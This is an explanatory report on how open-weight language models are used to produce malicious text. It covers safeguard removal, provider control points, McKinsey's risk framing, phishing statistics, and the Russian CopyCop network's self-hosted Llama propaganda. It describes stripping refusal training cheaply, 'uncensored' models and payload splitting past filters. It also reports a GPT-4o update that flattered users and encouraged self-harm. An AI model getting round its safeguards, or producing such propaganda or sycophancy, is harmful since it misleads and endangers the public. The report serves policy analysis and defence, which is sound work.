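# Malicious content from open-source language models: how it is made and spread, and what safeguards can do

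## Open-weight models and who can control their use

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training to improve its predictions. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or programming interface. These are called closed models, and ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Other developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Chinese families DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi are open-weight models.

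Both open-weight and closed models can produce malicious content, meaning text intended to deceive, defraud, harass or incite. Examples include propaganda under a false name, hate speech, and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up a password or a payment. The company behind a closed model can see each request and intervene. Most of the argument about open weights starts from the fact that developers can't see any requests once someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer.

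### What "open" covers

News reports and companies often loosely call these models "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a roughly equivalent system. Hardly any developers do this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the recipe for its training data.

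Withholding a model's training data while releasing its weights does little to prevent misuse. Someone who wants to generate ten thousand fake comments needs only the weights and a suitable computer. The missing data hurts researchers more, because they cannot trace a model's biases back to what it learned from.

Anyone who has a model's weights can self-host it, running it on hardware they control and outside any provider's monitoring. They can also fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on selected examples to change how it behaves. A law firm might do this with its own contracts. Developers do something similar before release to make a model decline harmful requests, and this refusal training is why a chatbot will usually turn down a request for a phishing email. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes one common method, in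 which people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on those ratings. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior, with no separate mechanism protecting it.

### Why people want the weights

Privacy is the most obvious reason to self-host an open-weight model. A hospital that does so can process patient records without sending them to another company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) names healthcare and finance as fields where this matters most.

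According to Mozilla, the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index of capability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla advocates openness and frames its findings favorably, but its developer survey also found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The obstacle developers named most often was infrastructure cost. Self-hosting takes money and skill, for fraudsters as well as for start-ups.

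Independent researchers need a model's weights for work that a provider's interface does not allow. With the weights, they can look inside the model, rerun an old experiment on exactly the same version, or study behaviour that a company's filters would block. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a team that needed a model without safety filters because it was simulating how people behave online, including toxic speech. Companies regularly retire closed models, which makes results that depend on them impossible to reproduce.

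Closed models also make users dependent on a few firms, because each developer alone decides what its model may say, for every customer. Open weights let others decide differently, or build things that no large company would bother with. Mozilla's examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, and a model that diagnoses cassava disease and is small enough to run on a farmer's phone with no signal. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights may increase competition among the companies that build on models, but are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

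These benefits come from the same properties as the risks. A hospital and a propagandist get the same privacy from open weights, and no developer can publish weights that provide it only to the hospital.

### How far the open models trail

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on 3 December 2026 by finding the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the leading open model's score on a common index. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model.

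Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one had a statistically significant lead. When it required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

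Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Epoch AI plausibly suggests that developers of open models may tune them more to the public tests. If so, the private tests are the better guide to general ability, and the true lag is closer to eight months than three.

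Even an eight-month lag between open-weight and frontier models gives little protection against malicious text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a tenfold increase in training compute made a model's arguments more persuasive by only about 1.8 percentage points, so a propagandist using last year's model loses very little. Self-hosting doesn't require a data centre either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. The lag between open-weight and frontier models matters more for hacking, where the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at 4 to 7 months in 2026.

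### Where a provider can stop misuse

A company that runs a closed model can intervene at several points when it handles a request. Most of those points don't exist when users run a model themselves.

| Control point | Closed model | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The provider can check who the customer is and ban them | The user needs no account to run the model |
| Request filter | Software screens the request before the model receives it | The user can switch it off or never install it |
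| Refusal | Training makes the model decline | Present in the original release, but removable |
| Output filter | Software screens the answer before the customer sees it | The user can switch it off or never install it |
| Logging | The provider can keep records and search them for patterns | No record reaches the developer |
| Withdrawal | The provider can patch the model or take it offline | The developer can stop offering downloads, but existing copies keep working |

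Two releases by OpenAI illustrate the last row. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recount in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from the model repository Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

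Refusal is the only safeguard that is distributed with the weights, and it is weak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers removed it, in one case from a model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. Most users do not need to remove it themselves, because other people have already published models without it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. These models circulate under labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

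Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Researchers have removed refusals from a closed model through the fine-tuning service that its developer sold. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that skilled attackers who got ten attempts could still bypass safeguards about half the time. But attackers on a closed service make those attempts under an account, and the company can log them, so a provider that misses the first scam email may catch the campaign at the five-hundredth. No such evidence builds up against users who host a model themselves.

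Many people who use open-weight models don't host them themselves but pay an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such a host knows which models its customers use, and that developers could work with hosts on monitoring. A host can ban accounts, install filters and keep logs much as the developer of a closed model can, if it chooses to. Repositories can take down stripped models, though copies move elsewhere. Licences can forbid malicious uses, but malicious users can ignore the terms. The table's right-hand column therefore describes determined users with their own hardware. Companies that did not make the model still have some control over how everyone else uses it.

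### Making text and spreading it

All six control points concern how text is produced. A fake news article does harm only once people read it, and distributing it takes separate work and resources. An influence operation, an organised and usually covert effort to shift opinion in a target population, needs websites or accounts that look genuine, an audience, and a way to stay online after platforms notice it. A phishing gang needs working email addresses and a way past spam filters.

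Bengio and colleagues note in their 2026 report that distributing content often costs more than generating it. If so, a model that makes text nearly free to generate reduces only the smaller expense. They also report that AI companies' investigations of influence operations found little sign that people widely shared the content, and that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated.

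Both findings are decent evidence that AI propaganda had not flooded the platforms, but poor evidence about self-hosted open-weight models. A company can investigate only what happened on its own service, so an operation that hosts its own model does not appear in the company's records. The 1% figure depends on somebody recognising text as machine-made, which is hard to do.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can't turn off email filters or platform moderation, because these act on the message or the account that sends it. They work the same way whether the text came from a person, a closed model or an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

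### Marginal risk

An open-weight model that will write a scam email is not, on that evidence alone, a new danger. People wrote scam emails before. What counts is the marginal risk, the harm that a technology adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with six steps, adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. Applied to phishing, it runs roughly like this:

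1. Name the threat: who sends the emails, with what resources, and how the model helps.
2. Establish how much phishing there is without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with the same models.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

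Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies on phishing and on disinformation both left out existing defences and gave no evidence of added risk. The researchers argue that showing a model can write something harmful covers only the first step, though they do not call those studies wrong.

Using this procedure, Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could tune open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could then run those models, and good defences were hard to find. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but that was in early 2024, and models have since become far better at finding them.

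For text, the advantage of a language model depends on what it replaces. Compared with hired writers, any language model can produce more text for less money, and in languages the operators do not speak. Compared with a template, which sends everyone the same words, it can vary the wording, so filters have less repetition to detect and each target can get a personalized message. A closed model can do all of this too, often with slightly better prose. An open-weight model differs in lacking the controls in the table. Its refusals can be removed, there is no log, and no company can cut the operation off. How much this helps a propagandist depends on how well the closed provider's controls work, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safe.

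The procedure's inventors list several limits. It does not weigh the harm of a release against the benefits, and it cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration was similarly cautious in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and advised the government to build up its capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grow.

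Casper and colleagues observe that researchers struggle to track where open-weight models spread and what people do with them, because their use doesn't pass through a central service. Step four therefore requires evidence that is often unavailable when people host the models themselves, and a small number of recorded harms is less reassuring for a downloaded model than for a closed one.

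## What McKinsey warned

McKinsey, a management consultancy, has published work on malicious content made with AI and on the use of open-source models in business, but it does not appear to have published a direct warning that people will use open-source models to produce malicious content. Readers have to infer that warning from a table of risks, a survey and a few interviews. McKinsey also encourages companies to use open-source AI.

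### Eight categories of risk

The table of risks comes from McKinsey's *Implementing generative AI with speed and safety*, a March 2024 article for executives whose companies are adopting AI. McKinsey (2025) reissued it in November 2025. McKinsey calls four of the table's eight categories "inbound", meaning they are likely to affect a company whether or not it uses AI.

| Category | What McKinsey includes | Inbound |
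|---|---|---|
| Impaired fairness | Biased results; AI content passed off as human work | No |
| Intellectual property infringement | Copying protected material, or leaking a company's own | Yes |
| Data privacy and quality | Misuse of personal data; poor training data | No |
| Malicious use | Falsehoods and deepfakes, scams and phishing, hate speech | Yes |
| Security threats | Weaknesses in AI systems, including the "manipulability of open-source models" | Yes |
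| Performance and explainability | Wrong answers, or answers nobody can account for | No |
| Strategic | Breaking regulations; harm to society or to reputation | No |
| Third party | Risks from other companies' AI tools | Yes |

Malicious use is inbound because a company that has never bought an AI tool can still receive a fake invoice written with one. McKinsey's examples in that row are close to what malicious content means in this report.

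McKinsey mentions open-source models only under security threats and does not explain what it means by their manipulability. It might mean that an outsider could tamper with the model a company runs, so that its chatbot leaks data or misleads customers, or that anyone can retrain an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The row is about weaknesses in AI systems, which favours the first reading. But its other example, payload splitting, fits the second better, because it involves cutting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces to get it past a safety filter. McKinsey does not connect open models with the phishing and hate speech it lists under malicious use.

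The rest of the article is mostly about harm to the company. Under inbound risks, McKinsey describes malicious use as deepfakes of a firm's representatives or branding that damage its reputation. It mentions large-scale misinformation and influence on politics once, in the introduction, as a reason executives feel uneasy. The 2025 reissue added a page on AI agents, but the four problems McKinsey raised there are internal, such as not knowing where staff use AI and having several committees review the same project.

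### Interviews and posts

In the McKinsey podcast *Managing the risks around generative AI*, Ida Kristensen, who co-leads the firm's risk practice, illustrates malicious text with a scammer who impersonates you and emails your uncle to ask for $1,000. The scammer can now write that email in any language, without the bad grammar that used to give such messages away.

After a 2025 security conference, Lewis, Kristensen and colleagues also wrote, in *AI is the greatest threat—and defense—in cybersecurity today*, that attackers use AI to produce phishing emails, fake websites and deepfake videos, and that personalised messages get past traditional detection. Liz Grennan, who led McKinsey's work on digital trust, named the scale and speed of malicious use as one of the hard problems in a 2023 interview, *An inside look at how businesses are—or are not—managing AI risk*. None of the three mentions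 open-source models.

Other organisations have directly linked open models to misuse. IBM's *Open source, open risks* describes developers' guardrails as one of the few things holding malicious actors back, and warns about open-source models that people can run without them. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profits, is concerned that people can fine-tune published weights to get around the original developer's safeguards. Carrier Management (2026) published a Reuters report on the risk that criminals will hijack privately run open models for spam, phishing and disinformation.

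### The survey of companies

McKinsey's main work on open models is a survey it ran with Mozilla and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity. *Open source technology in the age of AI*, published in April 2025, reports the answers of 703 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries. The survey found that 63% of their organisations used an open-source AI model. Among respondents, 76% expected use of open-source AI to grow over the next several years, and 60% said it was cheaper to implement than proprietary tools.

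Cybersecurity concerned 62% of respondents, regulatory compliance 54% and intellectual property infringement 50%. Political stability came last, at 8%. An earlier preview, McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, shows that security also influences which tools companies choose. Security and compliance was the leading barrier to adopting open-source AI, cited by 56%. When leaders preferred proprietary tools, they gave security, risk and control as a top reason 72% of the time.

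These answers are good evidence of what worries companies that use AI, but weak evidence of how much harm open models do to anyone else. A developer at an insurance company has to think about stolen customer data and lawsuits. Fake news sites aimed at voters in another country cost the insurer nothing, so it is unsurprising that few respondents picked political stability. The survey did not include voters or people who had lost money to a scam.

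McKinsey nonetheless viewed open-source AI favourably. It advised business leaders to pay close attention to the opportunities and expected many companies to combine open and proprietary models. Mozilla reported in 2026 that open models already accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use.

Encouraging companies to adopt open models is consistent with warning about malicious use. A company that refuses to use open models will receive just as many phishing emails, because the senders choose their own tools. Its decision affects its costs, its data and the behaviour of its own chatbot.

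### Which safeguards restrain a malicious user

McKinsey lists four measures for managing the risks of open-source AI:

1. Strengthen information security, for instance by limiting who can reach the model and its data.
2. Control the software supply chain, which means checking where each component came from and whether anyone has altered it.
3. Have a third party evaluate the model.
4. Add guardrails that limit what the model does.

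The survey also asked organisations that had adopted open models which guardrails they used. Adjusting prompts was the most common, at 49%. This means adding standing instructions to each request, such as telling the model to discuss only the company's products. Guard models came next, at 47%. These are separate models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that screen requests to the main model, or its answers, and block the ones they class as harmful.

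Another 35% used programmable guardrails, which are rules that developers write around the model. AI Alliance's *The state of open source trust* describes one toolkit for this, NeMo Guardrails, which can stop a chatbot from discussing politics, make it follow a set conversation path or specify how it responds to particular requests. Only 21% relied on aligned weights, meaning the model was trained to behave as desired.

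Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on an open model, and a customer asks it to write a message that impersonates the tax office. The guard model can block the request, and if it doesn't, it may still block the answer. But the bank's guardrails can stop this person only while they are using the bank's system. If they download the same model at home, it comes without those guardrails.

| Measure | What it does for the company | Effect on a malicious person who self-hosts |
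|---|---|---|
| Information security | Protects the company's model and data from intruders | None, unless they try to break in |
| Supply-chain controls | Reduces the chance of installing a model someone has tampered with | None |
| Third-party evaluation | Shows weaknesses before the company relies on the model | None once they have the weights |
| Adjusted prompts | Keeps the chatbot on its task | None; they write their own instructions |
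| Guard model | Blocks harmful requests and answers | None; they need not install it |
| Programmable guardrails | Holds conversations to the company's rules | None; they need not install them |
| Aligned weights | Makes the model itself more likely to refuse | Some, until they remove the training or download a stripped model |

Aligned weights, the least popular guardrail in the survey, are the only measure in the table that a malicious user downloads along with the model. McKinsey was advising companies on how to use open models safely, and the measures suit that purpose. But they do little to stop strangers from producing malicious content on their own machines, so a company that adopted all of them would still need to defend itself against that content.

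The most helpful advice on this is in McKinsey's podcast, where Kristensen recommends changing procedures so that employees never act on a voicemail request before calling someone back to verify it. She also wants staff to know enough about AI to notice when a message is odd, because controls alone will never be enough. Like a spam filter, a call-back works whichever model the scammer used. It can prevent the payment, though not the writing of the scam message. It doesn't help against hate speech or propaganda, where the harm doesn't depend on an employee approving a request.

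### The 138% rise in phishing sites

According to McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity's new hook*, the number of detected phishing sites rose 138% after ChatGPT launched. Its chart shows about 2 million sites in 2022 and nearly 5 million in 2023, under a statement that attackers use generative AI to accelerate phishing. The chart comes from McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider's next opportunity*, a November 2024 article advising security companies on how to win business in a market it values at $2 trillion.

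The figures are hard to trace. McKinsey credits a 2023 report by the security company Proofpoint. But Proofpoint's *2023 State of the Phish* (2023) drew on surveys of workers and security staff, 135 million simulated attacks and 18 million emails reported by users. None of these is a count of phishing sites. Proofpoint was also presenting the report by March 2023, too early to include a full year's total. McKinsey may have credited the wrong report.

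The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an international coalition of companies, police forces and governments, counts phishing sites. It has published totals for 2019 to 2022, quarterly figures for 2023, and totals for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Phishing sites reported to APWG | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.78 million | |
| 2020 | 1.85 million | +137% |
| 2021 | 2.85 million | +54% |
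| 2022 | 4.74 million | +67% |
| 2023 | 4.99 million | +5% |
| 2024 | 3.76 million | −25% |
| 2025 | 3.8 million | +1% |

McKinsey's figure for 2023 matches APWG's, but its figure for 2022 is less than half of APWG's, which is why McKinsey reports a surge. In APWG's data, the steep growth came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In 2020, when no such chatbot was available, the number of phishing sites grew by almost exactly the percentage McKinsey reported.

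The figures for early 2023 slightly support the idea that AI increased phishing. The number of phishing sites reached a record 1.62 million in the first quarter after ChatGPT's launch, 20% more than in the quarter before. But by the third quarter, while ChatGPT was still available, the count had dropped below a million, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023*. APWG attributes part of the fall to Freenom, a company that stopped registering new web addresses in January 2023. Freenom had given addresses away, and phishers had used them heavily for years. The number of phishing sites therefore depends partly on the cost of web addresses, which has nothing to do with language models.

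More recent numbers don't show an explosion either. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) counted 1.07 million phishing sites between April and June, 10% more than in the previous quarter. June had the highest count of any month since April 2023, but was still well below that month's count.

APWG's data also don't show that AI has made no difference. APWG counts sites that people report, and some email systems now stop users from forwarding suspicious messages to it. One site can also have thousands of links leading to it. Most importantly, the site count doesn't measure how convincing the messages are, which is where a language model should help most. If better writing doubled the share of people who fell for each scam, the number of sites could stay flat while losses rose. Some fraud, such as a forged email from an executive asking for a bank transfer, doesn't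 involve a website.

McKinsey gives a second, much larger figure in the same article, saying that phishing attacks have risen 1,265% since generative AI platforms began to spread in 2022. It cites no source, but the number matches one from SlashNext, a company that sells protection against phishing. SlashNext was counting malicious messages, not sites, between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2023. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) points out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had examined. If it scanned far more email at the end of the period than at the start, it would have found more phishing even if phishing had not become more common.

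McKinsey's article has a section headed "Attacks are increasing, with or without AI", a more careful claim than the one above the chart. To show that AI caused a rise, researchers would need to know which phishing campaigns used it and how they performed compared with similar campaigns that didn't. Even if ChatGPT had caused a rise, that would be little evidence about open models, because ChatGPT is closed.

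## The CopyCop propaganda network and its self-hosted Llama models

CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites whose operators very probably write most of its articles with open-weight models on their own servers. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, named the network. The wider operation, which other researchers call Storm-1516, also makes videos and works with influencers. The operators switched from a closed model to open ones, so the case gives some idea of what open weights added.

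### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly, an early site in the operation, posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists and an off-the-shelf professional design. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. They had downloaded the articles before the BBC exposed the site that December.

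Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the right-wing American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. One of the first rewritten articles carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Notes left in other articles mentioned a cynical tone toward NATO or a slant in favour of Republicans. The operators also had the model score possible source articles for importance, and a Fox News story about the US tax authority scored 75.

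Wack and colleagues found that the site's daily output after the switch to AI was 2.4 times its level in earlier, busier months. They chose those months as the baseline because the operators had slowed down shortly before the switch, and a comparison with that lull would have exaggerated the increase.

The operators also drew on more sources. Previously they needed articles that already had the slant they wanted, which limited them to a few hyperpartisan sites. With AI they could add the slant to a mainstream article or translate one from Russian state media. The researchers also estimated what share of each article dealt with each of 28 topics and calculated the article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero for an article on one topic and rises as the text spreads over more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this measures the mix of topics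 within individual articles rather than across a site, the change in sources is better evidence of breadth.

In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators apparently produced more articles without losing quality, though Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time.

All of this happened with a closed model, so none of the gains depended on open weights. OpenAI could have noticed the requests and shut down the account.

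### A server of their own

The operation continued after its exposure, and similar sites soon appeared under the names of other American cities. Recorded Future (2024) first described CopyCop in May 2024. In June, Recorded Future (2024) found that the operators altered and republished articles from real outlets within 24 hours, under the names of more than 1,000 fake journalists. Social media users shared few of these articles at first, and Recorded Future expected them to affect the American elections less than stories made for a particular target.

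The operators then seem to have lost reliable access to closed models. *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show* (Dissent, 2024) reproduces the opening of a Washington Post investigation into John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who created many of the sites. According to Russian documents that the Post reviewed, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, gave him money, in some cases after his sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems. A downloaded model solved the problem whether a provider had banned his accounts for propaganda or blocked users in Russia, because nobody could revoke his access to it.

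The US Treasury described the same arrangement when it sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, in December 2024. The Treasury said that a GRU unit had given the Center and its American facilitators money and guidance to build an AI server and a network of 100 websites, according to *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* by the research group gnidaproject.

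### How strong is the evidence for Llama?

Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) went further, concluding that the operators were very likely using versions of Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. Meta published Llama 3 in 2024 under a licence that forbids disinformation. The evidence for self-hosting is much stronger than the evidence for any particular model.

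Some of the evidence comes from text that the operators forgot to delete. An article published on a fake American site on 19 February 2025 included the model's reply to its instructions, with a remark that its knowledge ended in January 2023. This proves that a language model wrote the article but not which one, because many models could have produced the same remark.

Based on the date, Recorded Future decided that the closest candidate was a stripped version of the smallest Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights. It gave that model's knowledge cutoff as March 2023, but elsewhere it calls the model Llama 3. Meta's documentation lists March 2023 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and December 2023 for Llama 3.1, so the older model fits better, though its cutoff is still two months off. Recorded Future acknowledges that models often misstate their own cutoff, so the mismatch doesn't rule Llama out,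 and even an exact match would have been weak evidence.

The evidence for self-hosting comes mostly from Dougan. In March 2025, a web address linked to him displayed a login page for Open WebUI, software often used to chat with models on one's own machine, although it can also connect to commercial services. Three months later, in an interview with French television, he showed a script for producing articles. The script restarted Ollama, a program for running models locally, which strongly suggests that he was doing so. He also said that he did not use commercial AI services.

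The main reason to think the network uses Llama in particular is what Dougan himself has said. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. He said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune models on. His statements deserve some caution, because he likes publicity and *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that he once claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the name behind a hack of the US Democratic Party. But here they agree with the script and with the Treasury.

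Recorded Future also suggested two specific stripped models because they were the most popular ones of the right kind. This is a guess, because an influence operation's operators may prefer a popular download but could equally have used an obscure model or made their own.

An independent test partly supports the Llama theory. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. To see which model family fitted best, they had seven models rewrite the articles and measured how much the text changed. Models tend to alter machine-written text less than human writing. The results supported Llama 3 but also suggested models from the French company Mistral. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the operators could have hosted those themselves too.

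It is less clear that CopyCop's operators needed models with their refusal training removed. GPT-3 had rewritten news with a pro-Russian slant for DCWeekly even though OpenAI controlled the model. A request to make an article more critical of a president looks much like a request for ordinary opinion writing, so refusal training may not have been much of an obstacle.

### Mistakes in the published articles

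Recorded Future thinks the choice of model made the operators careless, or at least made them seem careless. Removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, and leftover text on the sites showed that the operators struggled to get answers in a fixed format their software could process.

Icard and colleagues found traces of language-model generation in 238 articles, about 9% of the total, across 50 of the 84 French sites. Of these articles, 81 contained text introducing the model as an expert, typically one with more than 30 years of experience. Another 42 contained stray English, including "Toutef", a cut-off "Toutefois", followed by "however". The remaining 115 included comments on the writing task.

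One of those comments was a ten-point checklist in which the model reported whether it had followed its instructions. The instructions included rewriting the source in French, leaving out the names of other media, condemning Macron and Zelensky, and speaking well of Putin. The checklist appeared in only one article, but the researchers could check some of its points against the whole collection. Quoted sentences made up 11% of the average propaganda article but 32% of the average article in a comparison set from the French press, which fits an instruction to remove references to other media.

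DCWeekly's articles contained similar notes when the site used GPT-3 to write them, so small or stripped models can't be the only cause. The operators were publishing thousands of articles that nobody had read first, so obvious errors like "Toutef however" stayed in.

### What the mass-produced articles are for

CopyCop added at least 200 sites in 2025, according to Recorded Future, in addition to 94 aimed at the German election that February. At least 141 posed as French media and 35 as American. A fictional fact-checking organisation published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, which the network had not used before. For the German sites, the operators used AI to rewrite mostly the same material separately for each one, as gnidaproject found in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network*.

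Most of these articles are filler. A fake newspaper with a single article about a corrupt politician would look suspicious, so the operators surround that article with weeks of rewritten news, entertainment and technology coverage. Many sites never publish anything else. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future examined, 29 had published only rewritten news. The other six had carried the network's own fabrications or appeared on social media.

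People do much more of the work on the fabrications. Recorded Future believes the Center for Geopolitical Expertise prepares most of them and Dougan prepares some. They include forged documents and interviews with fake whistleblowers, and some of the videos are deepfakes made with AI. A language model may also polish the text, because one "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack ended with a model's note about the clarity of its rewrite.

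In May 2025, for example, a fake French site falsely reported that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille with French aid money. Accounts that regularly promote the network's material then spread the story on social media and Telegram. Allied Russian networks such as Portal Kombat republish other stories, which makes it look as if several outlets have confirmed them. Recorded Future found that two influencers had used the same script to post links to another false story within 20 minutes of each other.

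### What the writing costs

DCWeekly alone averaged about 2,900 articles a month in the period that Wack and colleagues studied. If a whole network of such sites published 19,000 articles a month at 500 words each, it would produce 9.5 million words. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and three English words make about four tokens, so the output would be roughly 13 million tokens. The model would also have to process source articles of similar length, which would bring the monthly total to about 25 million tokens.

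| | Small model | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $1 per million tokens | 1 cent per word |
| Amount per month | 25 million tokens | 9.5 million words |
| Cost per month | $25 | $95,000 |

Both prices are assumptions that favour the human writers, since inference providers usually charge well under a dollar per million tokens for a model with 8 billion weights, and a cent a word is very low pay. If a person needed half an hour for each article, the work would take about 60 people working full-time. A graphics card producing 50 tokens a second would finish it in three days. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) likewise treats small models on ordinary hardware as enough for a sustained propaganda operation.

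The comparison still overstates what AI saved, because DCWeekly's operators had never employed 60 writers. They had copied and pasted articles, which was nearly free. With AI, they could reword the articles to make the source harder to trace, add a slant of their choosing, and publish in more languages.

The operation is therefore limited by tasks other than writing, such as registering hundreds of websites, inventing a scandal, filming a false witness and finding influencers with real followers. A tenfold rise in the price of text would raise the cost of running the model from $25 to $250. Without the influencers, the fabricated stories would probably have had as few readers as the filler.

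### Who runs the network

Dougan is a former Marine and sheriff's deputy from Florida who has lived in Moscow since 2016. In 2024 he said he owned several of the American sites but denied that they belonged to a Russian operation. He later denied any connection to the GRU or other Russian government bodies, according to an article from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO).

In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices that contradict the denial. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed his work. In 2022 and 2023 an associate, Yuri Khoroshevsky, regularly sent him proof of payments for running the fake websites. Lyndell identifies Khoroshevsky as an officer of GRU Unit 29155, which specialises in sabotage and political interference, working under cover as a deputy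 director of the Center. In May 2022 Khoroshevsky asked Dougan to promote two channels carrying a conspiracy theory about American laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia, and Dougan did so at once.

An anonymous person gave the German newsroom Correctiv access to the data and said the collection was incomplete. Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that Correctiv's reporters checked samples against other information and that one person confirmed sending Dougan an email found in the collection. The data also include a simulation of his program for mass-producing articles with AI. The payment records that Hock describes predate the reported move to a private AI server, so the claim that the GRU paid for the server still depends mainly on the Treasury and the Post's documents.

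Dougan's role since 2025 is disputed. Recorded Future says he very likely operates the newer sites, partly because one of them shared a Russian server with his personal projects. Gnidaproject agrees that he ran the fake media sites from late 2023 until late 2024 but found no clear evidence that he did so afterwards. It thinks he still helps make content, since his voice is audible in one campaign. If he no longer runs the sites, his remarks about Llama are weaker evidence of how the 2025 articles were produced.

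Other parts of the Russian state may also be involved besides the GRU. Gnidaproject examined leaked messages in which Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration, discussed the operation's results with someone who probably had GRU connections. One report she shared described the success of the story about the villa in Marseille.

The EU sanctioned Dougan himself on 15 December 2025 on the grounds that he receives Russian support and instructions for influencing elections (Faktenfackel, *CORRECTIV*, 2026).

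### How far the stories travel

Recorded Future rates CopyCop on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution to compare influence operations by how far they spread. Category one covers posts that stay within one community on one platform. Operations in category three have reached new audiences on several platforms, and those in category four have reached the mainstream media. In category five, celebrities or politicians repeat the message. Category six covers operations that lead to a policy change, some other concrete action or a call for violence.

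According to Recorded Future, CopyCop's stories routinely reach categories three and four and have reached category five. A DCWeekly story falsely accused Zelensky of buying luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues report that tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it.

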